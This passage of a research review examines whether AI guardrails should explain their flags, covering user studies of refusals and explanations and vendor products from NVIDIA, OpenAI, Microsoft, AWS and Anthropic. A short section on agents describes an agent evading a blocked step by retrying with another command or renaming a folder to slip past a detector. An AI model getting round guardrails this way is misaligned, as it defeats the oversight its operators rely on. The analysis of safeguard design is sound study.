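For example, if GuardAdvisor labels 2% of queries harmful and the model disregards the advice in 5% of those cases (β = 0.05), advising adds at most 0.05 × 0.02 = 0.001 forbidden answers per query, or one per 1,000 queries. Huang and colleagues argue that a specific explanation makes refusal more likely and so β very small. That is plausible, but their main experiments don't measure β with or without an explanation.

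They also claim that the system maintains safety and reduces needless refusals. The main experiments measure GuardAdvisor's own verdicts, not the advised model's final answers. A verdict counted as right only if the explanation was consistent with it. By this measure, GuardAdvisor was right about 95.08% of harmless queries and 85.95% of harmful ones. After the first stage of training, it had been right about 68.99% of harmless queries and 97.78% of harmful ones, so the later training reduced false flags but let more harmful queries through.

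The evidence on refusals consists of two examples, a request for a story with a sex scene and a factual question about intercourse. A blocking guardrail refused both. With GuardAdvisor's advice, the model offered a story without explicit detail and answered the factual question. But it did much the same without any guardrail, so the examples don't show that the explanation changed anything. They do show that blocking can be too strict, which is a good reason to let the model answer.

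The reported delay is small. GuardAdvisor took 22.1 milliseconds per query on average, compared with about 842 milliseconds for Llama-3.1-8B to answer a harmless query. That is surprisingly fast for a 7-billion-parameter model that writes an explanation as well as a label. With Llama-3.1-8B as the answering model, the whole system increased average response time by 2.67% if one query in 1,000 was harmful, and by 8.27% if one in ten was. With Qwen2.5-7B, the increases were 2.26% and 10.14%.

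These estimates include a second run of the model only for harmful queries. But the system also reruns the model when a harmless query raises an honesty or robustness concern, and those are the queries for which Huang and colleagues show that advice improves answers. If a fifth of harmless queries needed advice, the same calculation would give an increase of about 23% for Llama-3.1-8B. Huang and colleagues suggest running GuardAdvisor and the model at the same time and interrupting the model if a concern comes up, which would avoid most of the delay but use more memory.

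### Agents and blocked steps

In all these tests, a model writes or rewrites text. An agent is a language model that uses tools, such as a web browser or a file system, to carry out a task. If a guardrail blocks one of its steps, the agent has to find another way to finish the task or give up.

Suppose someone asks an agent to free up disk space, and a guardrail blocks it from deleting a folder of old backups. If the guardrail gives no reason, the agent might try the same deletion with a different command, or abandon the task even though it could have cleared the temporary files. If the guardrail explains that nobody may delete backups without the owner's approval, the agent can ask for approval or look for other files to delete. The marked words in the RAGLens test supplied a location, which this agent already has because it knows which step the guardrail blocked. Even a large benefit from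 those words would therefore be weak evidence about whether the agent needs a reason.

A reason could also help an agent get around the guardrail. If the agent is told that the command was blocked because it contains the word "backup", it could rename the folder and try again. Stating the rule is probably safer, because the agent then learns what it may not do but not how the guardrail detects it.

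## Experiments on users' reactions and judgments

An explanation that helps a model correct its answer may do little for a person reading the result. Researchers who study refusals mostly ask people how they feel about a reply. Those who study factual answers more often check what people decide after reading an answer, which shows whether an explanation improved their judgment or only their opinion of the system.

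### How people rate refusals

In *Let Them Down Easy!*, Zheng, Hu and colleagues (2025) had 480 people in the United States each rate eight chatbot replies, or 3,840 in all. Each request came with a motive for the participant to adopt. For the question "How do vaccines work?", the participant played either a medical student researching an assignment or someone writing a speech that would falsely call vaccines harmful. GPT-4o had written five kinds of reply to each request in advance: a full answer, a flat refusal, a refusal with a reason, a redirection (which refuses but offers related information) and partial compliance (which leaves out actionable detail without saying so).

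Each participant rated four full answers and one reply of each of the other kinds on scales from 1 to 7. The table shows how many points each kind of reply scored above or below a full answer, according to the coefficients in the paper's appendix.

| Reply | Satisfying | Helpful | Would use again | Transparent | Ethically appropriate | Frustrating | Disturbing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flat refusal | −3.45 | −3.68 | −2.98 | −2.63 | −2.36 | +2.85 | +1.58 |
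| Refusal with a reason | −2.68 | −3.08 | −2.19 | −1.10 | −1.45 | +2.31 | +1.20 |
| Redirection | −2.74 | −2.79 | −2.25 | −1.77 | −1.71 | +2.27 | +1.10 |
| Partial compliance | −1.41 | −1.42 | −1.21 | −0.94 | −0.62 | +1.11 | +0.26 |

Satisfaction was about 5.5 for full answers, 4.1 for partial compliance, 2.8 for a refusal with a reason and 2.1 for a flat refusal. Partial compliance lowered every positive rating by less than half as much as a flat refusal did. Adding a reason to a refusal improved all seven ratings, but by less than a point on each except transparency, where it recovered 1.53 of the 2.63 points that a flat refusal lost. Transparency was also its largest advantage over redirection. It was rated slightly less helpful than redirection, probably because a reason tells people why they aren't getting an answer but gives them nothing else to use.

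Oddly, participants found partial compliance at least as transparent as a refusal with a reason, although the researchers had instructed GPT-4o to make these replies "deliberately vague, ambiguous, or incomplete" and not to mention any limits. The survey asked how transparent the reply seemed about what to disclose. Participants did notice that they were getting less, since they rated partial compliance 1.34 points lower than a full answer for how far it complied with the request. But they may not have realized that the chatbot was withholding anything, because a chatbot with little to say can also give a vague reply.

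Zheng and colleagues didn't test the same partial answer with an added sentence saying that some details were left out and why, so it isn't clear whether people liked partial compliance because it gave them information or because it didn't visibly refuse. The result therefore isn't evidence that omitting details silently is better than OpenAI's safe completions, in which the model can say openly what it won't provide.

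Zheng and colleagues' figures don't support their further conclusion that people with malicious motives reacted more negatively to refusals than people with benign ones. Half the participants got full answers to benign requests and some form of refusal to malicious ones, and the other half got the reverse. The regression has separate terms to estimate how much the kind of reply, the motive, and which half the participant was in each add to a rating. But the reply and the motive together determine the half, so the software can divide the same effect among these terms in any number of ways, and the individual coefficients mean little.

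Adding up the coefficients for each situation avoids the problem. By this method, participants with a malicious motive were about 0.7 points more satisfied with a flat refusal than those with a benign motive, and about 0.6 points more satisfied with a reasoned one. Satisfaction with partial compliance was about the same for both motives. On transparency, partial compliance scored 0.55 points higher than a reasoned refusal when the motive was benign, but 0.22 points lower when it was malicious. Someone playing a propagandist can see why a chatbot might refuse, but someone playing a medical student may well feel insulted when given a reason for a refusal to explain how vaccines work.

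Most of the requests looked harmless, such as questions about the benefits of a balanced diet or the effects of inflation. Refusing to discuss a balanced diet seems absurd whatever the reason given. People might accept a reason more readily if they had asked for something plainly dangerous. The harmless wording also means the experiment can't show whether partial compliance is safe. In the OpenSafeIntent tests described earlier, high-level answers to dual-use requests were often unsafe.

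The participants were also playing roles, and they only had to rate the replies, not use them. A real student with an assignment due might like a vague answer at first, then find it much less helpful when trying to write the assignment with it.

Zheng and colleagues adapted three of their reply types from *As an AI language model, I cannot* (Wester, Schrills and colleagues, 2024), which compared a brief denial without a reason with factual, opinionated and diverting denials. One study used requests that the model was technically unable to fulfil, and another used requests that policy restricted. Participants found the brief denial more frustrating and less useful, appropriate and relevant. They generally appreciated the diverting style, which suggests that people value being offered something else to do. A bare refusal is therefore a poor baseline for testing a guardrail's explanations, because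 almost any addition could improve on it.

### Repeated refusals

A single refusal in an otherwise helpful session may feel different to users from a fifth refusal in a row. *Beyond the Single Turn* (2026), a paper on mental health support, argues for studying refusals as experiences that develop over an interaction. In *When AI Says "I Am Unable to Answer"*, Nahar, Lee and colleagues (2026) tested one part of this by varying how many refusals people saw.

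In one experiment, 599 people each saw 18 questions on subjects such as health, law and finance, with answers that GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro had written in advance. Some answers were true, and others contained hallucinations that the researchers had asked the models to produce. Depending on the group, none, two or four of the 18 replies were refusals. Some groups saw only a statement that the system couldn't answer, while others also saw a reason, either that it couldn't find enough relevant information or that it had found conflicting information.

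When users got two refusals, giving reasons raised their satisfaction with the refusals from 1.23 to 1.91 on a scale from 1 to 5. When they got four, reasons raised it only from 1.24 to 1.41, a difference that could be due to chance. Nahar and colleagues conclude that reasons help when refusals are infrequent but can't make up for frequent ones. Repetition might also explain the result. Users who got four refusals read each of the two stock reasons twice, and a sentence that seems informative the first time can sound like an excuse the second time. Reasons specific to each refusal might keep helping for longer.

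Even 1.91 is a low score. In every group that saw refusals, participants were more satisfied with hallucinated answers than with refusals, although they rated the hallucinated answers as less accurate than the true ones. Averaged over all 18 replies, satisfaction was 3.38 in the group without refusals and 3.21 in the group where two explained refusals replaced one true answer and one hallucination. The explanation therefore didn't fully compensate people for losing an answer.

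The researchers assigned the reasons to questions by rotation, and no system had actually searched for information and failed to find it. Participants couldn't know that, and the reasons still made them more satisfied when refusals were infrequent. An operator could presumably get the same improvement by attaching a stock excuse to every refusal, so higher satisfaction is not evidence that a guardrail's reasons are faithful.

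Refusals didn't change how accurate participants thought the other answers were. This matters for guardrails because a visible flag on one answer could lead people to assume that unflagged answers are safe to believe. The participants showed no sign of this, although a refusal isn't quite the same as a warning next to an answer. Neither refusals nor reasons changed people's average overall rating of the system.

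The overall ratings did vary with the need for cognitive closure, a preference for definite answers over uncertainty. People with a high need for closure rated the system that never refused 0.41 points higher than the systems that did. The gap between their accuracy ratings for true and hallucinated answers was also smaller, at 0.72 points compared with 0.93 for people with a low need. So the people who most dislike refusals may also be the most likely to believe a hallucination given instead.

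### Explanations that defend an answer

When a chatbot answers a factual question, it usually adds details that support the answer, whether or not the answer is correct. *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (Kim, Vaughan and colleagues, 2025) tested how these details affect people's decisions.

In one experiment, 308 people each answered eight questions with two possible answers, such as whether more than two-thirds of South America's population lives in Brazil. Fewer than half the people in a pilot study had answered any given question correctly without help. A fictional assistant called Theta gave the right answer half the time. Its answers came alone, with a short explanation, with three links to sources, or with both. The table shows how often participants answered correctly and how long they took on average.

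| What came with Theta's answer | Accuracy when Theta was right | Accuracy when Theta was wrong | Minutes when right | Minutes when wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67.2% | 21.8% | 1.05 | 0.89 |
| Explanation | 78.2% | 17.2% | 1.08 | 1.05 |
| Sources | 73.4% | 31.8% | 1.24 | 1.39 |
| Explanation and sources | 79.9% | 23.1% | 1.30 | 1.44 |

Each question had only two possible answers, so participants who answered incorrectly after Theta did had accepted its mistake, which is called overreliance. They accepted 78.2% of wrong answers given without an explanation and 82.8% of those given with one. Sources reduced overreliance to 68.2% but made participants take longer, even though they opened a link in only about 28% of cases.

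Whether an explanation or a set of sources is better overall depends on how often the system is right. If p is the share of correct answers, the percentage of questions that people get right is

with an explanation: 78.2p + 17.2(1 − p)

with sources: 73.4p + 31.8(1 − p)

People do equally well with sources alone and with an explanation alone when the system is right about 75% of the time. Below that, they do better with sources, and above it, with an explanation. Compared with a bare answer, an explanation helps once the system is right about 30% of the time. These thresholds are rough, because people might check less carefully if they knew a system was nearly always right. But they show why the same explanation could help users of an accurate assistant and harm users of a poor one.

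Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026), in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, used harder problems, from an Indian entrance exam in mathematics, physics and chemistry. They recruited high-school graduates, who could follow the explanations but were unlikely to solve the problems themselves. Each participant judged whether eight answers from the model DeepSeek R1 were correct, half of which were wrong, and earned 25 cents for every correct judgment. Participants were split into five groups of 25. One group saw only the answer, and the other four also saw, respectively, the model's written reasoning, a summary of it, an explanation arguing that the answer was right, and arguments on both sides.

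| What came with the answer | Correct answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Correct judgments overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60.4% | 54.2% | 53.8% |
| Written reasoning | 75.0% | 54.0% | 60.4% |
| Summary of the reasoning | 66.0% | 51.0% | 56.2% |
| Argument for the answer | 74.0% | 58.0% | 58.3% |
| Arguments on both sides | 67.7% | 46.9% | 60.4% |

Palod and colleagues conclude that reasoning and one-sided explanations increase false trust, which they define as the share of accepted answers that were wrong. By that measure, the group with no explanation did worst, at 47.3%, compared with 43.9% for the group shown a one-sided argument. Only the group shown the one-sided argument accepted wrong answers more often than the group with no explanation. The difference was about four points, which could easily be chance with roughly 100 judgments of wrong answers in each group. The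 clearest pattern is that the one-sided argument and the full reasoning made people accept more correct answers. Kim and colleagues found this too, but the Palod experiment adds little support for their other finding, an increase in overreliance.

These explanations all support the answer shown, whereas a guardrail's explanation of a flag usually gives reasons not to believe an answer. The results apply more directly to a corrected answer with supporting details, such as 1962 for the "Highwire" question with a sentence about the Rolling Stones. People would probably accept that answer more often with the sentence than without it. If the guardrail had mistakenly changed a correct year to 1972, a supporting sentence would probably make people accept 1972 more often too.

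### Liking an explanation and judging with it

Kim and colleagues asked participants to rate, from 1 to 7, how well each response justified its answer. Responses with neither an explanation nor sources scored below 3. With an explanation but no sources, correct answers scored 5.52 and wrong ones 5.51, so participants appreciated the explanations but rated the justification about the same whether the answer was right or wrong. Explanations also made people more confident in their final answers, even when the response was wrong. The share who wanted to ask a follow-up question about a wrong answer fell from 65.3% to 27.6% when the response included an explanation, so an explanation may stop people from asking the question that would have exposed the mistake.

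Palod and colleagues asked participants whether each explanation helped them understand how the AI had reached its answer. Participants said yes for 83% of the one-sided arguments, the highest share for any type of explanation, but they also accepted the most wrong answers with this type. They found the model's written reasoning helpful in only 56.5% of cases. They judged the answer correctly 55.8% of the time when they found the reasoning helpful and 66.7% of the time when they didn't. The unhelpful reasoning may have been muddled, and muddled reasoning may be more common when the answer is wrong. Even so, a developer who kept only the explanations that users found helpful could be discarding a useful sign that an answer is wrong.

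The same problem affects ratings of faithfulness. According to Palod and colleagues' review of earlier work, Sharma and colleagues found that people who saw one response at a time trusted responses with unfaithful explanations as much as those with genuine ones. This fits the earlier point that people's ratings measure plausibility.

Nahar and colleagues see a further risk in training models on such ratings. A user who suspects that an answer is wrong may still prefer it to a refusal, and a model trained on that preference will learn to guess. A company that chose between guardrails by asking users which one they liked could similarly end up with the one that flagged the fewest outputs.

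Satisfaction still matters because people may stop using a system that frustrates them. Zheng and colleagues found that a flat refusal lowered users' willingness to use the chatbot again by almost three points. An explanation that recovers 0.8 of those points could be worth including even if it doesn't improve anyone's decisions. But a developer would need other evidence to claim that the explanation helps people recognise mistakes.

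### Reasons for rejecting an answer

*Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness* (Si, Goyal and colleagues, 2023) used the task closest to reading an explained flag. Participants judged whether claims written to fool people were true or false. One group saw ChatGPT's true-or-false verdict on each claim with a short explanation. This resembles a guardrail that checks a statement from another source and explains its finding to a reader.

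Eighty participants, in five groups of 16, each judged 20 claims, half of them false. The table compares three of the groups. Its last two columns split the claims by whether ChatGPT's verdict was right, even for participants who didn't see the verdict.

| What participants saw | Accuracy on all claims | Where ChatGPT was right | Where ChatGPT was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claim alone | 59% | 61% | 49% |
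| Ten Wikipedia passages | 73% | 79% | 54% |
| ChatGPT's verdict and explanation | 74% | 87% | 35% |

On average, the explanations were as useful as the Wikipedia passages, and participants spent about one minute on each claim with an explanation, compared with two and a half with the passages. But when ChatGPT was wrong, people who read its explanation did worse than people with no help. Some said they found the explanations convincing because these quoted the passages, even when the quotation or the reasoning was wrong. This suggests that a fluent explanation could persuade readers to reject a true statement that a guardrail has wrongly flagged.

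It isn't clear how much the explanations contributed, because no group saw ChatGPT's verdicts without them. The verdicts were right 78% of the time, so a participant who copied every one would have done slightly better than the average participant who could read the explanations. The explanations evidently didn't help people catch many of ChatGPT's errors. They may have made people more willing to follow its correct verdicts, but a bare "true" or "false" might have done the same. The model was GPT-3.5, and a newer one would make fewer mistakes on these claims, but it's unclear whether people would catch more of the mistakes that remain.

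Giving people arguments on both sides can make them more critical. Si and colleagues had ChatGPT argue separately that each claim was true and that it was false. This reduced overreliance, but people were no more accurate than with the Wikipedia passages. One of the two arguments has to defend a false position, which can lead to strange reasoning. When ChatGPT argued against the claim that only one spacecraft has visited Neptune and that the planet has more than 13 moons, it said that Neptune has 14 known moons and that this contradicts the claim.

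In Palod and colleagues' experiment, the group shown arguments on both sides accepted the smallest share of wrong answers, 46.9% against 54.2% for the group given no explanation. This gap is again small enough to be chance, and the researchers report no significance test. The group's overall accuracy was the same as that of the group shown the model's written reasoning. Still, the two experiments found effects in the same direction on overreliance. A plausible explanation is that people are less likely to accept an answer when someone has given them a reason to doubt it.

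A guardrail that argued both sides on every answer would also give people reasons to doubt correct ones. Palod and colleagues cite a related study by Bo and colleagues, which tested several ways to discourage overreliance on language models. The interventions reduced overreliance but didn't make people's reliance more appropriate. Overreliance will also fall if a warning makes people distrust every answer equally, or if a guardrail flags answers at random.

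Kim and colleagues' experiment hints at what would help people tell right answers from wrong ones. Three of Theta's 12 explanations for wrong answers contradicted themselves. One said that more than two-thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, then gave Brazil's population as 213 million and the continent's as about 430 million. Participants accepted fewer wrong answers when the explanation contradicted itself than when it was consistent or absent. The researchers found these contradictions in the responses and didn't assign them at random, so the three questions may have differed from the others in other ways. But the result makes sense, because the figures let people check the answer themselves.

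A guardrail could point out such a contradiction by highlighting the two population figures, which would direct the reader to the evidence without a written reason. Nahar and colleagues cite a study by Leiser and colleagues in which highlighting possible hallucinations helped people approach responses more cautiously. Kim and colleagues mention studies in which researchers highlighted uncertain parts of a response or added expressions of uncertainty, and only some of these methods helped people rely on the model appropriately. Greater caution is useful only if people apply it to the right statements, so the benefit depends on how often the highlighted words are wrong.

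None of the experiments described here shows readers a corrected answer with and without the reason for the correction. Theta's explanations support a single answer and don't mention that the system had rejected another. Si and colleagues' participants saw reasons for rejecting a claim, but no replacement for it. The refusal experiments compare replies with and without reasons, but a refusal gives people no answer that the reason could help them judge.

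A note telling the "Highwire" reader that 1962 replaced 1988 would give evidence for the new year and reveal that the system had made a mistake. The evidence might make the reader more willing to accept 1962, as Theta's explanations did. Learning of the mistake might make the reader less willing to accept 1962, or more careful in checking the next answer. If the correction was itself wrong, knowing the original answer could keep the reader from accepting the error, provided that the reason for the change isn't too persuasive.

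## Evidence from deployed systems and the people who run them

Companies that sell guardrails have had to decide whether a flag should come with a reason. Their documentation shows what developers receive by default and what takes longer or costs extra. These defaults are fairly weak evidence of whether explanations are needed, because they reflect what a company expects customers to pay or wait for, and a useful explanation may still be off by default. But they do show that the companies expect mostly developers, not chatbot users, to read explanations.

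### What guardrail products return

NVIDIA's *LLM Self-Check*, a documentation page for the NeMo Guardrails toolkit, describes a check that gives no reason for its decision. The toolkit sends the chatbot's answer to a language model with a question such as "Is this output illegal, unethical, or harmful to any person?", asks for a yes or no, and converts the reply to True (allow) or False (block). If the answer is blocked, the user sees "I'm sorry, I can't respond to that" unless the developer has written a different message.

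A longer sample prompt lists six conditions, including that the answer be polite, address the user's question and contain no personal information. The checking model replies "yes" if the answer breaches any of the six, so the verdict doesn't show whether the answer was offensive or just unhelpful. The toolkit can also block an answer for a reason unrelated to its content. A checking model that reasons at length can reach its token limit, 1,024 by default, before it gives a yes or no, and the toolkit treats the empty reply as unsafe. It logs a warning so that a developer can find the cause, but the user sees the same apology as for a dangerous answer.

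OpenAI's guardrail library can give reasons but leaves them out by default. OpenAI's *Hallucination Detection* describes a check that compares an answer with a company's documents and returns a verdict and a confidence score. If the developer turns on "include_reasoning", the check also returns a written reason, the type of error, and the supported and unsupported statements. In OpenAI's example, the unsupported statement is "Our premium plan costs $299/month", and the reason is that the pricing claim contradicts the documented information. The reason doesn't include the right price, so a developer or a model correcting the answer would have to look it up.

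OpenAI advises developers to have guardrails give reasons during development and debugging but not in production. It claims that leaving reasons out cuts the median time for a check by 40% on average (18% to 67%, depending on the model) and that detection works just as well. Both claims come from OpenAI's own tests, and it doesn't publish side-by-side detection scores for the two settings. The time saved matters because the checks are slow. With the default model, GPT-4.1-mini, the median check took about 7 seconds, and one in twenty took more than 43 seconds.

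Turning reasons off in production removes them where it may be hardest to tell false flags from correct ones. OpenAI tested the check on 300 statements, half of them contradicted or unsupported by financial filings from Microsoft, Oracle and Ford. With the threshold set to catch 80% of the bad statements, 80.6% of GPT-4.1-mini's flags were correct, which means 120 correct flags and about 29 false ones. In a real service, probably far fewer than half the answers are bad. If 50 answers in 1,000 were bad, the same error rates would give 40 correct flags and about 183 false ones, so only 18% of the flags would be correct. A company's real answers may be easier or harder to check than the test statements, but anyone sorting 223 flags would want to see at least the disputed statement, which the default setting omits.

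Microsoft divides its service in much the same way. Its *Groundedness detection* describes two modes for checking whether text is "grounded", meaning supported by the source documents. A fast mode for live applications returns only a verdict. The other mode explains each unsupported passage, and Microsoft recommends it for development and debugging. A May 2024 version of Microsoft's *Quickstart* warned developers that requesting reasons increased processing time and incurred extra fees. IBM's latest Granite Guardian model also has one mode that writes out its reasoning and another that gives only a score.

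Microsoft's service can also correct an answer, a feature that is still in preview. In one of Microsoft's examples, a customer asks for the current interest rate and the chatbot answers 5%. The source gives the rate as 4.5% "as of July 2024". The service returns "The interest rate is 4.5%." This matches the source's figure but omits the date, so a customer who asked in 2026 would get a two-year-old rate with no sign that it might be out of date. Showing the source sentence next to the answer would reveal the problem. Microsoft claims that automatic correction reduces manual review time for large volumes of text, but it gives no measurements.

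Amazon's cloud business, AWS, sells a check that routinely returns reasons. AWS's *What are Automated Reasoning checks in Amazon Bedrock Guardrails?* describes how the check compares a chatbot's answers with written rules, such as a company's leave policy. Software first converts the rules into formal logic, and the customer reviews and tests the result. When the chatbot answers a question, language models translate the exchange into the same logical terms, and the software checks whether the answer follows from the rules. The check returns its findings without blocking anything, and the customer's application then shows, rewrites or withholds the answer.

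In an example from AWS's *Integrate Automated Reasoning checks in your application*, an employee who has worked full-time for two years asks about parental leave, and the chatbot says that they are eligible. The translation is roughly

full-time = true and months employed = 24 → eligible for parental leave = true

If the rules prove the answer correct, the finding is "valid" and lists the rules that prove it. If the rules contradict the answer, the finding is "invalid" and lists the rules that the answer breaks. If the answer is correct only under some conditions, the finding is "satisfiable" and contains one scenario in which the answer is true and one in which it is false. For example, if only full-time staff qualify and the employee hasn't mentioned their hours, the false scenario would include "full-time = false". The application could then ask "Do you work full-time?" before answering,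 so the user would benefit from the explanation without reading it.

When an answer breaks a rule, AWS recommends sending the finding and the rules to a language model, asking it to rewrite the answer, and checking the new version. After two to five failed attempts, the application should show either the best version with a warning or a preset message. AWS also recommends logging each version of the answer, the findings and the policy version so that an auditor can reconstruct the correction.

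AWS calls these explanations mathematically verifiable. They are more likely to be faithful than a reason that a language model writes after its verdict, because they list the rules the proof used. But the proof covers only what the translation captured. AWS gives the example of a student who says, "I can submit my homework late because I have a fake doctor's note." The check might find this valid if the policy has no variable for whether a note is fake. The explanation would then faithfully cite the rule about doctors' notes as the basis for a wrong verdict, and it could mislead a reader who takes "valid" to mean that the whole statement is acceptable.

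### How GOV.UK Chat chose its message

Organisations rarely publish their reasons for choosing a guardrail design, but the team behind GOV.UK Chat, the British government's chatbot for questions about official guidance, published a short record of its decision. According to *Output guardrails* (2024), red-team testing, in which people deliberately try to make a system misbehave, had exposed problems that the team didn't think it could fix by changing the chatbot's instructions. The team therefore decided to check each answer after the model had written it.

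The team considered calling a language model separately for each rule, calling it once for all the rules, and training a model specially. It listed transparency as an advantage of separate calls and a weakness of the single call. It chose the single call, using OpenAI's GPT-4o, because testing had shown good accuracy with lower costs and less delay. It also had a deadline to meet for a live pilot.

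The team also considered whether error messages should tell the user which guardrails an answer had failed or only that a guardrail had been triggered. It chose the general message. It explained why it used a single call but not why it chose this wording, so we can't tell whether it thought that names would confuse people or help them evade the check, or whether it just had no time. It expected to revise the messages and admitted that they would at first fall short of the design standard in the rest of the service.

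The team's main concern for live use was false flags, and it would accept missed faults in a closed pilot. A user who hit a false flag would have learned that a check had stopped the answer, but not which rule to dispute. NVIDIA's default apology reveals less. Cost and a deadline outweighed transparency in this early version. The team recorded no test comparing the two messages with users, so its choice is little evidence of which message served them better.

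### When a flagged request goes to another model

Some companies respond to a flag by passing the request to a different model. The user still gets an answer, so the change is easy to miss, much like a silent correction. However, the system usually acts on the request or the conversation, before the first model has finished an answer.

On 2 September 2025, OpenAI's *Building more helpful ChatGPT experiences for everyone* announced that ChatGPT would begin routing sensitive conversations to reasoning models. Later that month, paying subscribers complained that the model they had selected wasn't always the one replying, and one wrote of "silent overrides" and "secret safety routers". According to TechRadar's *OpenAI responds to furious ChatGPT subscribers who accuse it of secretly switching*, subscribers couldn't turn the switching off, and it wasn't particularly clear when it happened.

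Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, responded in a statement that the programmer Simon Willison (2025) reproduced on his blog. Turley said that the system might switch models when a conversation touched on sensitive and emotional topics, that it decided this for each message, and that ChatGPT would say which model was active if a user asked. The Decoder pointed out that the switch was obvious only to users who asked. OpenAI had announced the plan in advance, but users can't learn from a general announcement which of their messages the system has rerouted.

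In a post on OpenAI's forum, *GPT model switching and lock to "restricted version of GPT‑5" without consent?*, a subscriber describes ChatGPT declining to comment on how they looked in a photograph. Support staff explained that a safety test was moving some messages to GPT-5 but didn't say whether it had caused this refusal, and the subscriber still suspected a bug that OpenAI didn't know about. One post can't show how common such confusion was. A notice might also have done little for the many subscribers who objected mainly to losing the model they were paying for.

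Anthropic tried visible and invisible guardrails in the same product. When it released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, it sent requests flagged for cybersecurity or biology to a weaker model and notified the user. It also flagged requests that seemed aimed at building frontier language models. Fortune (2026) reported that Fable 5 still answered these, but with "interventions to limit Claude's effectiveness" that the user couldn't see. Anthropic estimated that these interventions would affect about 0.03% of traffic.

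The reaction was hostile. Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen* quotes the AI researcher Nathan Lambert calling the plan "appalling". Some critics worried about academics who test models. Researchers can set aside answers affected by a visible refusal or switch, but if the drop in quality is hidden, they count those answers as the model's best work. Others said the secrecy made it hard to trust any Anthropic release. The practice covered very few requests, but anyone who received a poor answer could wonder whether theirs was one of them. Nahar and colleagues found no such loss of confidence in other answers, but their participants could see every refusal.

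Anthropic reversed the policy the day after the announcement and apologised for making "the wrong tradeoff". A statement to developers, which Willison also reproduced, explained the original choice. People can probe a visible safeguard to find out what triggers it, so it has to be robust, which takes time. Anthropic said it could target an invisible safeguard more narrowly and release the model quickly with very few false flags. This is a serious argument for silence, since a narrower check interferes with fewer legitimate users, but users flagged by mistake have no way to find out or object.

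Under the new policy, flagged requests of this kind went visibly to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. According to Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5*, users now see a notice of the switch and a label on the answer naming the model that wrote it. They can report a mistaken flag. They can also turn off automatic switching, in which case a flagged request pauses the conversation. Newer Opus models work similarly, according to Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Opus 5*, except that the system blocks attempts to extract the model's internal reasoning instead of passing them to another model.

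The notice tells users that a switch has happened but not why. The checks cover everything the model reads, including files, search results and saved memory, so text the user never typed can cause a switch. Anthropic suggests editing the previous message before trying again. A user who doesn't know which passage triggered the check would have to guess what to edit, and if the passage came from a search result, rewording the question might not remove it.

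When a request is declined, developers using Anthropic's API get a category and a sentence of explanation. In the example from Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback*, the category is "cyber" and the sentence, which adds almost nothing to it, is "This request was declined because it could enable cyber harm." An application could use either to choose a suitable message for its user, but a developer would learn very little from them about why a harmless request had failed.

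These cases show that people can object strongly to undisclosed changes. They are weaker evidence about explanations, because users were reacting to several things at once, including secrecy, worse answers and the loss of a model they had chosen. When Anthropic changed the notice, it also moved flagged users from a deliberately weakened Fable 5 to a less capable model working normally, so even a much calmer response would not have shown that disclosure was the reason.

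### What reasons do for developers and reviewers

OpenAI, Microsoft and AWS all say that explanations help developers. Microsoft claims in a blog post that written reasons let customers find the unsupported part of an answer and judge how serious the problem is. According to the same post, the service highlights unsupported passages before it writes any reason, so customers may find them mostly through the highlighting. The documentation for the three companies' checks doesn't report how long developers took to fix a fault with and without reasons, or how many false flags they recognised. There seem to be no published interviews, surveys or usage logs that could test the companies' claims.

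A post on the AWS news blog gives the most concrete account of how a reason could help someone revise a rule. In it, a developer tests a policy on sample cases with known answers. When a test fails, the developer can look at the rules that caused the contradiction and decide whether to improve the policy or correct the test. Suppose a company gives parental leave after 12 months of employment, but the software recorded the rule as 24 months. An answer telling someone who has worked there for 18 months that they qualify would fail the check, and the finding would identify the misrecorded rule. If the check returned only "invalid", the developer might have to read through the whole policy to find the error.

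This is probably the most favourable case for explaining flags to developers, because the explanation identifies the rule they need to change. A detector trained on examples has no such rule to edit. The example is also a demonstration by the seller, with no measurement of time saved. AWS claims in *Automated Reasoning checks in Amazon Bedrock Guardrails add new policy refinement workflows* (2026) that new automated workflows help customers improve their policies "with less manual effort". If so, software will do some of the work for which developers would have used the explanations.

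Anthropic greatly reduced the number of flags from its biology check in a live product. At launch, the check sent almost all biology questions to a weaker model. The Understanding AI article reports that the question "What is protein?" triggered it. According to Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026), staff then rewrote the rules for what the check should catch, describing harmless uses in detail. They asked experts inside and outside the company for comments, produced new training data and retrained the check. In Anthropic's own testing, biology-related switches to the weaker model fell by about 85%.

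That figure is the reduction in all biology switches, not only those caused by false flags. Anthropic says it verified that the new version still generally caught harmful and dual-use requests, but it doesn't publish how many the check missed before and after the change. It also doesn't credit explanations of individual flags for the reduction. The company had deliberately made the check too broad, so staff already knew why harmless questions were triggering it. They had to work out where the boundary should be and train the check to recognise it. User reports may have helped with that, and users could report false flags only because they could see the switch. A notice without a reason may work nearly as well as one with a reason for gathering such reports.

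Developers also have to decide which rules to keep, and a reason for each flag may not be the best guide. Das Antar, Huan and Banovic presented a statistical method for making this decision in *Do Your Guardrails Even Guard?*, a paper at a 2025 conference on AI and ethics. Their guardrails are instructions in the model's prompt, which steer the output rather than check it afterwards. The method gives each instruction a probability θ of being switched on and estimates which values of θ bring the model's outputs closest to those that experts expect. An estimate well above 0.5 suggests keeping the instruction, one well below 0.5 suggests dropping it, and one near 0.5 means it makes little difference.

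The method scores a set of probabilities by

likelihood of θ ∝ 1 / D(expert results ‖ model results under θ)

where D, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far apart two distributions are and is zero when they match. Suppose experts rate half of a set of résumés as good. If the model rates 80% as good without a certain instruction and 55% with it, D falls from about 0.22 to 0.005, and the likelihood is about 44 times higher with the instruction. Trying every combination would be expensive, since 10 instructions and 1,000 résumés would need about a million queries. The researchers therefore allow for a smaller network that learns to imitate the model's decisions.

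Das Antar and colleagues tried the method on judging résumés and predicting whether offenders would reoffend, with some useless instructions mixed in. They report that the selected instructions brought the model closer to expert expectations than it was with no instructions. But the likelihood compares overall proportions, so an instruction could score well by making the model approve the right number of résumés, even if it approved the wrong ones. The researchers say the method could help engineers understand what each instruction contributes. This explains a rule's effect across a whole dataset, which can justify removing the rule, but it wouldn't tell a reviewer why the system had rejected a particular applicant.

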